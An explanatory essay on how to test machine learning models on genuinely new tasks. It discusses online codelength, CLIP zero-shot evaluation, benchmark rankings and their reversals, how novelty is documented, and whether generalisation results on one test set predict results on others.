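Several versions of the argument come from research on language. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama et al., 2019) aims to reward models that learn new tasks quickly. It compares a model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples with one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and then levels off at 92%. If the models are tested only after training, the second scores higher, although the first arguably learns better.

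Their measure, the online codelength, counts how many bits of correction a model needs while it works through the $N$ labelled examples of a task:

$$\ell = \log_2 k + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example $i$ after training on all the earlier examples but before training on example $i$. The correct label takes few bits to encode when $q_i$ is high.

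In a hypothetical task with ten classes and four examples, every model needs $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, to encode the first label. If a fast learner gives the next three correct labels probabilities of 50%, 80% and 80%, its total is 5.0 bits. A slow learner that gives them 12.5%, 25% and 80% needs 8.6 bits, although both models end up equally good.

Yogatama and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018, using questions about Wikipedia passages. Further training on other language tasks, including question answering, barely raised BERT's final score, from 86.5 to 87.1 out of 100, but it cut the codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. A major reason was that BERT had already learned to produce answers in the required form, so it no longer had to start with uniform guesses on the first 10,000 examples. A short codelength can therefore come from practice on a similar task as well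 as from a general ability to learn.

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, objected to fine-tuning a model on one part of a dataset and testing it on another, because a spurious correlation in the first part will also be in the second. For example, workers who had to write a sentence contradicting a given one often inserted "not", so models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contained a negation. Linzen proposed that experts write tests that nobody would use for fine-tuning, and that models learn each task from separate data, preferably from a few examples.

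A separate training set changes the data but not necessarily the task, so this proposal partly addresses the problem of distributions. Linzen also wanted models to train on a standard collection of text. By his estimate, the leading language model of the time had trained on about 40 times as many words as BERT, so comparing their scores showed little about their designs. BioBench, unlike ImageNot, has the same difficulty because it compares models with different training data.

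Radford and colleagues cite both papers when they recommend zero-shot and few-shot tests on broad collections of datasets. They suggest that such tests encourage more robust models and measure performance more accurately. There they draw on CLIP's scores on the seven natural shifts of ImageNet, which test new images, not new tasks.

The evidence about tasks comes from linear probes. Probes on CLIP's features scored higher on other datasets than probes on the features of models with similar ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that ImageNet training had fitted those models too closely to its own task. But CLIP was also trained on different, much more varied data, so the comparison doesn't show that a different kind of test would have produced better models.

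### Whether rankings are enough

Researchers who compare methods may not need to know how accurate a model will be elsewhere. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark's most important job is to put models in a reliable order. They imagine two identical benchmarks in which someone has replaced different shares of the labels with random ones. If the share is $r$ and there are $k$ classes, a model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected score of

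$$(1-r)\,a + \frac{r}{k}$$

With 1,000 classes and a fifth of the labels random, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 72% and 64%. With two-fifths random, they would score about 54% and 48%. The random labels lower both scores without changing which model scores higher.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, but it also explains why they have become less dependable. Models now train on different and often unknown web data, so a worse model can rank higher because it trained on more data similar to the test. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same examples of the task before testing. This makes the comparison fairer, but the task is then no longer new. The test shows which model is best after fine-tuning,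 while a user who has no labelled examples needs to know which is best without it.

Another weakness of ranking models over many tasks is that adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two. We then add a third model, C, which is last on the first three tasks and second on the other two.

| Model | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Average rank | Average rank before C joined |
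|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | – |

Model B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging accuracies instead of ranks avoids this reversal, but it treats a percentage point as equally important on every task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom may need 99% or more.

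The mushroom example also shows that a ranking doesn't measure absolute performance, since the best of five mushroom classifiers may still be dangerous. A ranking is enough to choose between designs trained on the same data, but not to show that a particular model is good at visual tasks in general.

### What counts as new

It is hard to show that a task is new to a model trained on web data. Developers can record which datasets they used to choose between versions of the model, and testers can hide tasks from the developers. The training data are a bigger problem. A search can find copies of a photograph, but the model could have had practice at judging distance from captions, diagrams or driving lessons, and no single search would find all of it.

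Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how new a task is. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult the generalisation is. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) objects that this framework gives no quantitative measure of that difficulty, and proposes its own index. Chollet does define intelligence formally, using a theory that measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But no general procedure can compute that length, so the definition doesn't give testers a way to calculate how different classifying plankton is from classifying pets.

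Without such a scale, a tester can still report the evidence that a task was new, preferably before seeing any scores. Useful facts include when the task was published, whether a search of the training data found similar images, and whether the texts accompanying those images gave away the answers. The texts matter because a model can have seen the images in training without having seen the task, as with CLIP and the copied photographs in Country211.

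Removing all test material before training would be cleaner, but Radford and colleagues point out that developers would have to know every future test in advance. Novelty therefore usually has to be documented for each model, and the documentation will have gaps if the model's training data is secret.

New tests also stop being new, as ARC-AGI-3 did within months. One response is to keep collecting examples that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such "dynamic" benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. The proof concerns repeated rounds of training and collecting difficult examples, so it doesn't show that replacing old tasks with different ones would fail. Replacing tasks does cost more than collecting more images.

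### Tasks that are hard to explain

A model may fail a new task because nobody explained the task well. Radford and colleagues found that using better phrases for the class names and averaging over several wordings raised zero-shot accuracy by almost five points on average across 36 datasets, about as much as they gained from using four times the compute. They also warned that some visual concepts are hard to specify in words alone, and questioned whether a zero-shot test means much for specialist tasks such as finding tumours.

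A fully trained linear classifier on the same features helps to show whether low zero-shot accuracy comes from poor wording or poor features, because with enough data its accuracy is roughly the most that a zero-shot classifier could reach. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.82 across datasets. On most tasks where CLIP did badly from class names alone, the trained classifier also did badly.

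Some of this correlation arises because certain datasets are harder for any classifier. Still, it suggests that poor wording is not the main reason CLIP does well on some tasks and badly on others. Wording can matter a lot for a single task. The two accuracies were within three points on only five datasets, and both were above 90% on all five.

A fair test of a specialist task should therefore include a few labelled examples, or an expert's description of what to look for. Giving people the same instructions also helps. If they can count the objects in a picture and the model can't, the instructions probably aren't the whole problem, although a model may need different wording from a person.

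An unclear task is still a practical problem for someone who can only describe it to the model in words. But a better description or a few examples can fix that, whereas a model with poor features needs more training.

### When the use is already known

A clinic that wants a model to grade eye disease should test it on the clinic's own scans. The model's accuracy on plankton images adds almost nothing to the decision about whether to use it. Chollet agrees that a test of one task is the right measure if that task, exactly as specified, is the end goal.

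Even a direct test doesn't settle whether to use the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that as a separate decision inference, which requires that the rule for acting on the score reflect the costs and benefits, be fair to different groups of people, and cause no undesirable wider effects.

Raji and colleagues go further and argue that benchmarks should always test concrete, well-defined tasks. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, and say that adding more rooms would not make the claim true. They recommend studying broader behaviour with other methods, such as audits, analysis of individual errors, and experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

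Developers of general-purpose models don't know all the uses in advance. Anyone can make a new classifier with CLIP by writing down some class names, so no developer can test every such classifier before release. Radford and colleagues give the example of asking CLIP to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. This use has serious social consequences, and AI may be unfit for it.

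Results on varied new tasks can at least show where to be careful. If a model can't count objects in simple rendered scenes, a laboratory should test its counting before using it to count cells. Freiesleben and Zezulka also see a role for broad capability scores, because users need information that applies to many tasks and is still feasible to collect. But such scores need test data that represent the ability, and a theory of what it is and how it relates to other abilities. No such theory of "general visual ability" is widely accepted. Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a broad score isn't enough to approve a model for a particular use, but it can still help people decide what to test next.

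### A set of new tasks is also a sample

Raji and colleagues call the tasks in general benchmarks "samples of convenience". Their example is GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Its makers gathered about 30 proposals from colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons such as licences and complicated file formats. Image benchmarks have similar origins. Zhai and colleagues picked VTAB's 19 tasks by hand, and Radford and colleagues call their own 27 datasets "somewhat haphazardly assembled".

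Choosing tasks at random would help, but nobody has a list of all visual tasks to draw from, and the results would still be quite uncertain. Suppose one model beats another by 2 points on average over 19 randomly chosen tasks, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error is $8/\sqrt{19}$, or 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6. Testing more images within each task would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Halving the interval would take about four times as many tasks.

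Whether a small set of tests is informative also depends on how well success on one test predicts success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this with language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences are logically related, for instance whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on that dataset and on seven others.

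A model that improves in distribution usually improves elsewhere too, so the raw scores would be correlated for an uninteresting reason. Boglioni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score on test set $d$ from the in-distribution score at the same moment $t$, and kept only the difference:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{ID})$$

This closely resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from successive versions of one model instead of many different models. If the curve predicts 70% on one test set and 60% on another, a version that scores 74% and 57% has differences of +4 and −3. The partial correlation between two test sets $d_1$ and $d_2$ is then

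$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

The correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern. Results on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the correlations reliably stronger. Individual models also scored very unevenly across test sets. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a similar one but 49.7% on a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs, where guessing gets 50%.

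Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers' effective robustness on artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. In both cases, a single out-of-distribution test set is a poor basis for calling a model robust.

The language study is weaker evidence about new tasks because all its test sets use the same task. Several of the OPT models also scored close to chance on some test sets, and differences between near-chance scores are mostly noise, which can't correlate reliably with anything. Boglioni and colleagues don't know whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. Their method also removes whatever the in-distribution score shares with the other scores, and some of that may be the general ability a tester wants to find.

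For images, the most direct evidence that results on some tasks help to predict results on others comes from the six practical datasets. These datasets had something in common that ImageNet accuracy did not measure, which is the kind of relation between tasks that the argument depends on. But the researchers fine-tuned the networks on each task, so this evidence doesn't show how well models would do on new tasks without that training.
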